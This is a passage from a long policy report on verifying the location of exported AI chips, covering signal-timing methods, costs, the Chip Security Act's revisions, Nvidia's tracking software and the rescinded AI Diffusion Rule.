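3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

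Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The round trip covers the distance twice, so the formula is:

maximum distance in km = (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2) × 200

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server.

Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to Kuala Lumpur, and the nearest landmark is about 300 km away in Singapore. If the chip replies in 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 km of Singapore, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. But if the reply took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away at the speed of light in fibre. Kuala Lumpur and southern China are both within that distance, so the reply couldn't show which one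 the chip was in.

With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

### How many servers, and how precise?

Internet traffic seldom takes the shortest path. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that passed through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covered 11,050 km, although Moscow and New York are about 7,500 km apart. Detours like this make chips look farther away than they are. After trying the method on real delay data, IAPS expected that the strictest version, which assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, would fail to confirm a nearby chip's location quite often, perhaps more than half the time.

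An undated implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how to reduce the problem. The landmarks first measure how long messages take to travel between them, which shows how delay relates to distance on the actual network. Each landmark then contacts the chip about 20 times and uses the fastest reply, since congestion may delay any single message. If the result looks suspicious, the system repeats the test over hours or days before flagging the chip. Calibrating to the actual network gives a tighter estimate, but the limit on the chip's distance becomes statistical rather than physical. The recommended method's curve relating delay to distance covers about 95 percent of the observed cases, so some errors are inevitable.

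The plan cites one test that located computers to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks in Europe, and another that achieved similar precision with 450 in the United States. Both tests located ordinary networked computers, not AI chips in foreign data centres. A precision of 100 km is more than enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it is not enough at every border. Gdansk in Poland, for example, is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies sites close to restricted countries as the ones that need unusual accuracy. The plan would put more landmarks there or add secure satellite positioning.

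The system would be cheap compared with the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmark network between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is less than the price of two shipments like the one to Kuala Lumpur. IAPS's summary gives a much lower total of under $1 million to set up and run a system for several years. The difference probably depends on how many servers the verifier maintains.

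### Other ways to find a chip

Governments and companies could check a chip's location in at least four other ways.

| Method | Main cost | Coverage | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed reply | Chip software and landmark servers | Chips that are installed and online | The operator of the servers |
| Satellite positioning | A receiver and antenna | Poor inside data centres | The chip's owner |
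| Vendor monitoring software | Modest, once the vendor has built it | Customers who install it | The vendor and the customer |
| On-site inspection | Staff and travel for every visit | A small sample | The inspector and the site's records |
| Legal attestation | Paperwork | Every sale, on paper | Whoever signs |

Satellite positioning such as GPS is the most precise method, accurate to about three metres in good conditions. But the signals often can't get through data centre walls, and they are easy to fake. IAPS therefore recommends GPS only for owners who have little reason to cheat.

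Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. It can give the company and its customers much more information than a timed reply can, but a regulator who relies on it has to trust a company that profits from selling the chips.

An inspector can find out things that signals can't show, such as who runs a building and whether it has enough power for the chips it supposedly contains. Avellar and Grunewald rate inspection as highly effective but too expensive for routine use. Inspectors can also be fooled. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a site with non-working copies of servers they had already sent to China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs.

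Another proposal is a cheaper spot check, in which BIS would pick a chip at random and ask its owner to send it to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had sold the chip to China would struggle to meet the deadline. BIS would first need a register of who owns each chip, and it doesn't have one.

Legal attestation means that an exporter or buyer signs a statement about where the chips are. It costs least and makes lying easier to prosecute, but Lui allegedly falsified signed paperwork too. Attestation works best for companies with a reputation to protect. It may also be the only practical method, apart from inspection, for secure data centres that keep their chips off the internet.

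### What engineers have tested

Engineers have run a prototype of the timed check on Nvidia H100s. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the prototype used servers rented from Google's cloud service, so a verifier might not need to build a network from scratch. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". It showed that an H100 can take part in a timed, signed exchange, but it did not show that the method would work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may not want to cooperate.

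Estimates of the time needed vary accordingly. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald list location verification among the methods that could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four years. That study covers treaties between governments, and a government could put far more effort into cheating than most smugglers could.

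In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*, which assesses the method's viability and value for money. CSET found that timed replies were also the cheapest option it considered, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

The security of these checks is less settled. A signature identifies a chip only while the chip's key stays secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead, a method that was up to 100 percent accurate in small tests. IAPS expected a timed check to deter most smugglers but not the most capable governments.

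Imperfect location checks may be good enough for a sanctions regime. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware checks should aim to make cheating noticeable rather than impossible, as nuclear inspections do. If smugglers need a specialist team to hide each batch of chips, they will move fewer chips.

### The technical objections

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that any tracking feature gives attackers something new to exploit. The same chips run in American government and military systems, so a flaw could reveal where those systems are. The group worries more about a feature that lets someone disable chips remotely. Supporters reply that a timed check does much less. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says that the software would use the identity feature already in the chips and could neither read their data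 nor switch them off. That answers the fear about remote shutdown, as long as nobody later adds a shutdown feature. The new software could still have a flaw, and only outside testing of the finished code could show how serious that risk is.

Chip engineers also worry about cost. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon recalls that location tracking would have raised the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5. An extra $3 would ruin a product that cheap, but the servers in the Lui case cost about $280,000 each. Infineon instead gave its chips a cryptographic identity. Advanced AI chips already have one, and a timed check can use it.

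The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's best objection is that a chip's location doesn't show who controls it. Even a perfect location check would pass a server in Singapore whether it belonged to Google or to a shell company training models for a Chinese firm. This is why the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule that extended licensing to more countries, also requires data centres and exporters to investigate who owns their customers.

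### What a late or missing reply proves

A fast, correctly signed reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the server, but a slow reply is weak evidence of the chip's location, because the chip may be far away or have a poor connection.

A missing reply has even more possible explanations. The chip may be broken, switched off, behind a firewall, in a warehouse or in China. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American computing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent each year. At that rate, about 450 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would stop replying every year because they had failed. One missing reply is therefore weak evidence of smuggling, but if a whole order from one reseller stopped replying in the same week, it would be worth investigating.

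A new chip also can't reply until someone installs and connects it. Smugglers usually divert chips before then, while they are in transit, so the 27 servers in the Lui case might never have replied from Kuala Lumpur. A rule could make a missing reply suspicious by setting a deadline for each chip's first reply and requiring owners to report chips they resell or retire. Without these requirements, a verifier could not tell a diverted shipment from a delayed one.

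### Who follows up a failed check

Supporters of the Chip Security Act favour an approach in which companies would hold the location data and tell BIS only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A compliance officer at the company that sold the chip would then be the first to judge a failed check, and would have to decide how many missing replies are suspicious. The customer in question might be one of the company's best.

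The decision could also have legal consequences. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers generally aren't liable for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they knew the reseller planned to divert them. But a company that sees warning signs has a duty to inquire, and it may not deliberately avoid information. A pattern of failed checks would probably count as a warning sign.

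If the company reports the problem, BIS still has to find out what happened. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a live video tour, in which an auditor tells staff which racks to open, and sending an inspector if doubts remain. They would let BIS accredit private auditors for this work because its own officers can visit few sites. No accreditation system exists yet, and a visit abroad may also need the host government's cooperation.

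A prosecutor then needs evidence of who was responsible. According to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, the FBI, BIS's enforcement office and the Defense Department's criminal investigators worked together on the Lui case. The alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, and the arrest came in October 2026. An alert from missing servers might have started the investigation sooner, but the agents would still have needed the bank records and emails to show who sent the servers to China.

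## Why was chip location verification resisted, and what changed?

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on May 8, 2025. The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip sent abroad. Exporters would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong customer, or that someone had tampered with it.

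A week later Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House, the *Chip Security Act* (2025). Its eight original sponsors, four Republicans and four Democrats, included John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, who led the House select committee on China, and Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips. The bill was a response to the China committee's report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used advanced Nvidia chips, according to ANI's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors* (2026).

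Sen. Tom Cotton presented tracking as a way to sell more chips abroad. In a statement from his office, he said better security would let the United States "continue to expand access to U.S. technology". The same argument appeared in the bill's opening section, which suggested that tracking might justify looser export controls and larger shipments to friendly countries. The argument was well timed because the Trump administration was abandoning a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip sales to most of the world.

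In Wilson's terms the bill was still entrepreneurial politics, with the cost falling on a few chip designers, chiefly Nvidia.

Under another part of the bill, Commerce and the Defense Department would have had a year to study mechanisms that went well beyond location, including ways to check what computation a chip was performing and "methods to modify the functionality" of smuggled chips. Commerce would then have had two years to require any mechanism it judged appropriate. A chipmaker could reasonably read this as a path from finding smuggled chips to disabling them remotely.

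### Beijing summons Nvidia

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip it had designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had called the technology for tracking and remote shutdown mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risk of "back doors", hidden ways into a chip, and to supply documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors.

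The bill hadn't left committee, and a location check would not have affected an H20 sold legally in China, since the chip would be where its licence allowed. But the study of ways to modify smuggled chips gave some basis to the question about shutdown. Researchers had described these mechanisms as feasible in order to persuade American officials, and a Chinese regulator now used the same claim as grounds for suspicion. Few technical papers consider how a foreign government might use their claims.

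In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia sold very few afterwards. The tracking proposal was not the only reason. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy from domestic suppliers such as Huawei, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly offended Chinese leaders by saying on television that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip. Still, Nvidia could now argue that merely proposing a tracking rule had put American sales at risk.

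### Nvidia's case and the Clipper chip

Nvidia made its public argument in an August 5 post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." A kill switch is a feature that lets someone disable a chip remotely. Reber argued that any such control would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. He rejected the comparison with phone features that find or erase a lost handset, because the phone's owner chooses and controls those.

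Most of Reber's post was about remote shutdown, and the bill's supporters correctly replied that a timed location check can't shut down a chip. But the bill they backed also ordered a study of modifying smuggled chips, so his objection had some basis in the bill.

His historical example was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The NSA had designed it to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and the government would keep a copy in two halves, one at NIST and one at the Treasury. With legal authorization, investigators could obtain both halves and listen to a suspect's calls.

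Every call also carried a short block of data that identified the chip and contained the key for that call in a form investigators could unlock. The receiving chip wouldn't work unless this block passed a check based on a 16-bit number, which has only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a caller could try fake blocks until one passed, usually in less than an hour. The call would still be encrypted, but investigators couldn't decrypt it. Few private customers bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the design within a few years.

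The comparison with location checks is weak on the main point. The government held copies of keys that unlocked private conversations, so anyone who stole them could have listened too. In a timed location check, the secret key never leaves the chip. The verifier needs only the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't forge one. A thief who broke into the verifier's records could learn where chips are, which matters for a military site, but couldn't read what the chips were processing.

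Blaze's attack let a phone's owner defeat the government's access, but it did not let outsiders into anyone's phone. A smuggler would likewise try to defeat a location check, so the result is more of a warning to the bill's supporters than to Nvidia's customers.

The commercial lesson from Clipper also applies only in part. People who disliked Clipper could easily buy another phone or use free encryption software. A company in Singapore or France that wants the fastest AI chips has few alternatives to Nvidia, so it would probably accept a location check. Chinese buyers, however, could turn to Huawei, and their government was pressing them to do so.

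Nvidia and other companies in an industry group also said that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland. This claim mattered legally because the bill let Commerce require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day it became law. If the industry could show that no tested method existed by then, it might avoid the requirement. Supporters had a prototype and cost estimates, but nobody had yet run a location check on a large fleet of chips.

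### Worries in other importing countries

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that any weakness the feature introduced would also affect allied countries that rely on American chips. The bill would also have let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip it covered, and an allied government might not want a foreign agency to know where its data centres are.

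Some countries also have data localization laws, which require certain information to stay inside their borders. If a location check sends information to a server abroad, a data centre operator could break local law by obeying American law. A chip's location is rarely personal data, so ordinary privacy laws may not apply. But verification software can collect much more than location, and operators of government or banking systems face stricter rules.

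Importing countries can also police the trade themselves. In July 2025 Malaysia, a major transit point, began requiring a permit for anyone who re-exports American AI chips. The permit wouldn't stop a smuggler willing to forge paperwork, but Malaysian officials run the system and keep the records. An American rule that ignored such systems would give up useful help. Beijing continued to object to the whole approach, and in July 2026 it denounced the bill and two other proposed chip controls as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

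### How the requirement loosened

House drafters began rewriting the bill before Beijing or Nvidia had complained in public. The U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), which replaces the bill's entire text, is dated July 15, about two weeks before China summoned Nvidia. Later versions changed the bill further.

| Version | Deadline for the rule | What exporters would have to be able to show | When they would have to report a problem |
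|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | 180 days | Where each chip is | When they have credible information |
| July 2025 draft | One year | Where each chip is, by any of several methods | When they have credible information |
| August 2025 draft | One year | That a mechanism "permits" location verification | When they have credible information |
| March 2026, as approved in committee | One year | Whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern", as far as practicable | Whenever a check can't rule this out |
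| June 2026 amendment | One year, after a 210-day study | The same, as far as Commerce's study recommends | Only if Commerce decides to require it |

The longer deadline addressed the complaint that tracking was untested by giving Commerce and the companies time to test it. The harm from the delay depends on how much smuggling continues. Epoch's middle estimate for 2024 and 2025 works out to about 19,000 physical chips a month. At that rate, roughly 115,000 more chips would reach China during the extra six months, though a rule issued in 180 days would not have stopped all of them.

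The July draft also listed several ways to comply. A chip could answer a trusted server, as described in the previous section, or the exporter could rely on periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site. An American company could instead certify that all its chips were accounted for, if Commerce agreed that it had continuous control of them. This helped cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which run their own data centres abroad and preferred certification to installing new software. It also made the rule workable for secure sites that keep chips off the internet.

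The drawback was that the bill no longer guaranteed anyone would track a chip electronically. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the audits only have to be "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unscheduled visits. Rehman has no legal training and calls her post lightly researched, but the text she quotes supports her reading. The servers that defendants allegedly staged in the Super Micro case illustrate why inspectors need surprise as well as access.

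Two other changes dealt with the fear of a kill switch. By late August the drafters had deleted the study of workload checks and of modifying smuggled chips. They also added a clause stating that the Act did not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which makes a chip work only in certain places. This gave Huizenga a simple answer to Nvidia without weakening location tracking much. But the clause doesn't forbid a kill switch, and the June 2026 version adds that Commerce keeps all its other enforcement powers, so the wording would do little to reassure a Chinese buyer who distrusted the original bill.

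The drafters removed some likely opponents by narrowing the bill. The July version covered only chips marketed for AI data centres, so makers of powerful gaming cards had less reason to object. It applied to chip designers and exempted companies that only manufacture chips, such as Taiwan's TSMC. The drafters also specified that the Act did not mandate hardware-based location verification, which spared Nvidia an expensive redesign. The system would therefore have to rely on software and the chips' existing security, which smugglers with physical access to the chips are the people most likely to defeat.

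#### The power to waive the rule

The July draft let Commerce waive the bill's requirements if foreign chips were undermining its goals. Commerce would first have had to issue a "foreign direct product rule", which extends American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology. It would then have had to give Congress seven days' notice, with figures to justify the decision.

The waiver addressed the strongest economic objection, that buyers might turn to Huawei chips that came without American tracking. It also gave a Commerce Secretary who disliked the policy a way to avoid it. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga filed in June, extended the notice period to 30 days. To waive the requirement under that version, the Secretary would have to find that tracking placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that it was inconsistent with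 national security, and that existing export powers had not solved the problem of foreign chips. These tests are demanding, but the same Secretary would decide whether they were met.

#### Unfinished drafting

Huizenga had also tried to use the previous year's defence bill. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), dated August 29, still contained a drafter's question in brackets, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?", and an unfinished deadline, "Not later than ??". The amendment never became law, and the committee took up the separate bill again the following spring.

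The bracketed question was a good one, because an agency required to keep a register of chips would need to know whether to list each chip, each server or each shipment, and how often owners had to update the register. A researcher who had designed the check could have answered the question in a page. In the June 2026 version, the register was still optional and its contents were largely undefined.

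#### From location to diversion

The May 2025 bill would have had exporters verify where a chip was. By March 2026, the committee's version called only for checking whether someone had illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern", which the June amendment defines as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country Commerce names. A company could do this without revealing a chip's exact position, which reduced the privacy problem. But a chip that moved from its licensed owner in Malaysia to an unknown company in Thailand could now pass the check. The original bill would have required the exporter to report that transfer if it learned of it.

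The committee also strengthened the bill's reporting requirement. The May 2025 version required exporters to report a problem only when they had "credible information". A chip that stopped replying might never have been reported, because a missing reply proves little. The March version that Rehman quotes said the final rule must require exporters to tell BIS whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. Exporters would then have had to explain missing replies.

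Huizenga's June amendment weakened this again. The March version said the final rule "includes" a reporting duty, while the June version said it "may include" one. The June version also required chip security mechanisms only to the extent consistent with Commerce's own study, so the department could weaken the rule by writing a cautious study.

The same amendment ordered Commerce to consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, along with companies, outside experts and the public. It also widened the attestation option from American companies to any entity that Commerce judged reliable. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, and had to offer flexibility where a country's data laws conflicted with them. An ally could then accept attestations while resellers on a known smuggling route faced electronic checks. But smugglers may move to whichever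 country has the lightest rules, and every government has a reason to lobby for an exception.

Some of the June additions favoured enforcement. Anyone who broke the rule would face the existing penalties for export violations. The rule would also come under the special procedures for export controls, which limit lawsuits against the government, so a chipmaker would find it hard to challenge in court.

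No public record shows who asked for each change. Rehman assumes that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' main trade group, lobbied for the longer deadlines. That is plausible, but the drafters may also have listened to BIS, which would have had to write the rule.

### The committee vote

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0. Bloomberg Government may have described an earlier step in the same meeting.

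The concessions probably helped win the unanimous vote by reassuring members who worried about cost or security, but the committee already favoured tighter controls. In January it had voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which threatened Nvidia's sales far more directly. The 2025 version's original sponsors came equally from both parties, so it might have won a comfortable majority as well. The concessions may have done more outside the committee, by leaving the industry fewer objections to raise with Senate negotiators and White House officials.

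Smuggling prosecutions also helped the bill. A week before the vote, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, which Bloomberg Government said gave the bill "new urgency". *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, described how defendants allegedly used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. On March 25, prosecutors announced another case involving what the newspaper called 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. At more than $280,000 each, these were probably whole servers. Members could now cite specific people and shipments instead of relying on estimates of smuggling.

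The bill's supporters also argued mostly about China's military. The day before the vote, the hawkish national security group FDD Action called the bill critical national security legislation in its *Action Alert* (2026). Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said America needed confidence that its chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Huizenga cited the White House's own AI Action Plan (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). That plan, released in July 2025, had recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips, so a Republican could support the bill without opposing the president.

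### From committee to the defence bill

The House never voted on the Chip Security Act separately. On June 28 Huizenga filed his amendment to the annual defence bill, and by mid-July lawmakers were moving to include the act in that bill along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. The three measures could now pass together, although opponents of one might resist all of them.

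Accounts differ on how far the Senate had gone by November. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* says that the Senate's version already included all three measures. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a ban on exporting some chips as part of a proposed Senate amendment on November 23, and adds that the House had passed nothing comparable. In either case, the measures seem to have depended on negotiators keeping language that only the Senate had written. The GAIN AI Act was in the same position a year earlier, and negotiators dropped it.

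In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a company already suspected of smuggling, and was reinstated 11 days later. US intelligence officials reportedly considered the former executive a Chinese asset, an allegation Beijing called unfounded. Lau and colleagues report that Huang's reinstatement strengthened the push for chip controls in the defence bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for restrictions, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called new limits highly probable, according to The Business Times.

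The scandal also weakened Nvidia's argument about smuggling. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On December 1, 2026, he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, who was at the closed session. In writing, Huang maintained that the company had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. That claim is compatible with his concession, but it is a poor argument against a rule meant to detect smuggling that the seller doesn't know about.

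Huang's troubles were only part of the explanation. The committee had approved the bill unanimously seven months before the scandal began, and by July lawmakers had chosen to pass it through the defence bill. The election gave Republican leaders a reason to pass their own version before Democrats took control of both chambers in January. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Democratic Speaker, also wanted the restrictions in the final bill. The scandal mainly made it harder for anyone in the leadership to speak up for Nvidia.

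Lawmakers were also angry with the Commerce Department. According to Lau and colleagues, The New York Times reported that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the Justice Department took over the case. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. By May 2026, the department had also approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, almost twice Epoch's middle estimate of the number smuggled, though none had shipped. A location check would not have flagged any of these chips, because Commerce had allowed them to be in China.

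This is in tension with the Chip Security Act. At least in the June version, Commerce would choose the mechanisms, decide whether companies must report failures, and be able to waive the requirements. Congress was about to leave the most important choices to a department that many members of Congress accused of acting too slowly on smuggling.

### Nvidia adopts tracking software

Nvidia had been building its own tracking system, Fleet Intelligence. It presented the system in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Customers install a small open-source program on their servers. The program can read information about the chips' identity and condition but cannot change anything, and it sends what it reads to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The system also uses communication delays to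 judge whether chips are in authorized places, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

On November 30, the day before Huang's closed testimony in the House, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the software. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia also created a team for national security and global intelligence. Reber's post had defended optional software that the customer controls, but foreign neoclouds would now have to install the program to do business with Nvidia.

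The announcement undercut the industry's claim that tracking was untested. Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 chips, and Infobae had reported that Nvidia privately told a member of Congress it could track its chips. After that, a company would struggle to argue that no feasible technique existed on the day the Act became law.

Nvidia's location verification requirement may also have been meant to show that Congress didn't need to act, but it has several gaps as a substitute for a law. Nvidia gave no start date, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A more serious gap is that the requirement applies to neoclouds, while many smugglers allegedly divert servers before any data centre installs them. TecnoAndroid reports that the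 software can cryptographically confirm the identity of Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. A prototype had already shown that an H100 can sign a reply, so this may be a limit of the software rather than the chip.

Nvidia could also drop the requirement. If Congress rejected the Act and the scandal faded, nothing would oblige the company to keep it. A customer who objected could threaten to buy elsewhere, and Nvidia would have to weigh lost sales against a voluntary policy.

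The software could still make a law easier to carry out. BIS could accept it as one way to comply and avoid building its own system. BIS would first have to decide how far to trust the seller's own records, perhaps by letting independent auditors test the software and compare its results with visits to a sample of sites. Foreign cloud companies would also need to know what Nvidia does with the information it collects, whether the system is voluntary or required by American law.

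### The sign-off on December 3

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had the last say on the chip measures, after House and Senate leaders had agreed to them. Cotton's bill had gone to his committee in May 2025, and the negotiators wanted his agreement before they put its provisions into the defence bill. On December 3 he signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Eastland reports that he approved the measures shortly before opening a televised hearing with Huang.

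People familiar with the talks told her that the three bills had changed little. She describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The word "or" suggests that the wider choice of methods survived. If so, some exporters could comply by counting chips, without timing signals to locate them. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, described the act in more ambitious terms, saying that any chip leaving the country should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

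By December 4, leaders had not released the final text of the defence bill, and Congress had not passed it. Until the text appears, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether it keeps the June version's optional reporting duty or the waiver.

President Trump hadn't endorsed the measures, though the White House had added language to the AI Overwatch Act. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects him to sign anyway because he wants the defence bill's money for the military and the Iran war, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*. In the same report, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65 percent. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so a late change to the text is now a more likely threat to the measures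 than the bill failing.

If Trump signs the bill in late December and it keeps the June schedule, Commerce's study would be due in July 2027, a proposed rule in September and a final rule in December. Commerce could then take until about the end of 2030 to require stronger mechanisms, or decide not to require any.

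## Which other technically designed proposals failed politically?

The Chip Security Act remained under consideration because its sponsors kept dropping requirements. Three other proposals with designs at least as detailed did worse: a federal rule that rationed AI chips by country, a California bill on the safety of very large models, and a series of plans to license such models before release. All three also had technical weaknesses, so political opposition may not be the only reason they failed.

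### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Officials wanted to stop smugglers from routing chips to China through other countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and its closest allies.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost freely. About two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy essentially none. Every other country was in a middle tier and had a quota.

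BIS set the quotas in units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the precision of its arithmetic. Each middle-tier country could import 790 million units through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and could double that by signing a security agreement with the United States. A buyer of up to about 1,700 H100s a year needed no licence, and those chips didn't count against the quota.

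Companies could avoid the country quotas by meeting security standards and becoming "verified end users". An American or top-tier company with this status could build data centres in most of the world, but it had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, which are the numbers produced by training that make a model work.

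Nvidia stood to lose sales and said officials had drafted the rule in secret. Oracle, which was planning a large data centre in Malaysia, criticized it more harshly. Microsoft first said it could comply, then asked the new administration in February to move friendly countries out of the middle tier. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in that tier, and two European commissioners objected on the day of the announcement. The public would gain if the rule kept powerful AI away from hostile governments, but few organized groups defended it. Among the developers, Anthropic was the main one that did.

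The rule formally took effect in January, but companies didn't have to comply until May 15. That gave its opponents four months to persuade a new president who had no stake in it. On May 13, as Trump began a trip to the Gulf that produced large chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Commerce didn't need a vote to do this, and the exemption from ordinary rulemaking that had let BIS issue the rule quickly also made it easy to drop. Mayer Brown still described the rule's status in 2026 as a policy of non-enforcement.

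Bad timing only partly explains why the Diffusion Rule failed. The Trump administration kept the core of the controls on chip sales to China that BIS had introduced under Biden in 2022. Those controls were also complicated and cost Nvidia money, but both parties wanted them, and the country they hurt most was China, an adversary. The Diffusion Rule imposed limits on friendly governments that could complain to the president in person.

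#### Was it a bad rule?

The administration called the rule overly complex and bureaucratic, and the criticism had some merit. BIS would have had to track quotas for more than 100 countries and check the security of data centres around the world, with a staff that already struggled to inspect ordinary exports. It was also awkward that Poland had a quota and Germany did not, because goods move between them without customs checks.

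The exemption for small orders also left room for smuggling. The 27 servers in the Lui case would have held about 216 H100s if they had the usual eight chips each. That is roughly an eighth of what one buyer could import each year without a licence, and a smuggler could set up several buyers. Anthropic supported the rule but asked BIS to lower the limit for licence-free imports.

However, the rule might have caught larger schemes. Singapore's entire basic quota was about 50,000 H100s, so Megaspeed could hardly have imported anything like 136,000 chips there without verified status. But many of those chips probably arrived before the rule would have applied, so it isn't clear how many it would have stopped.

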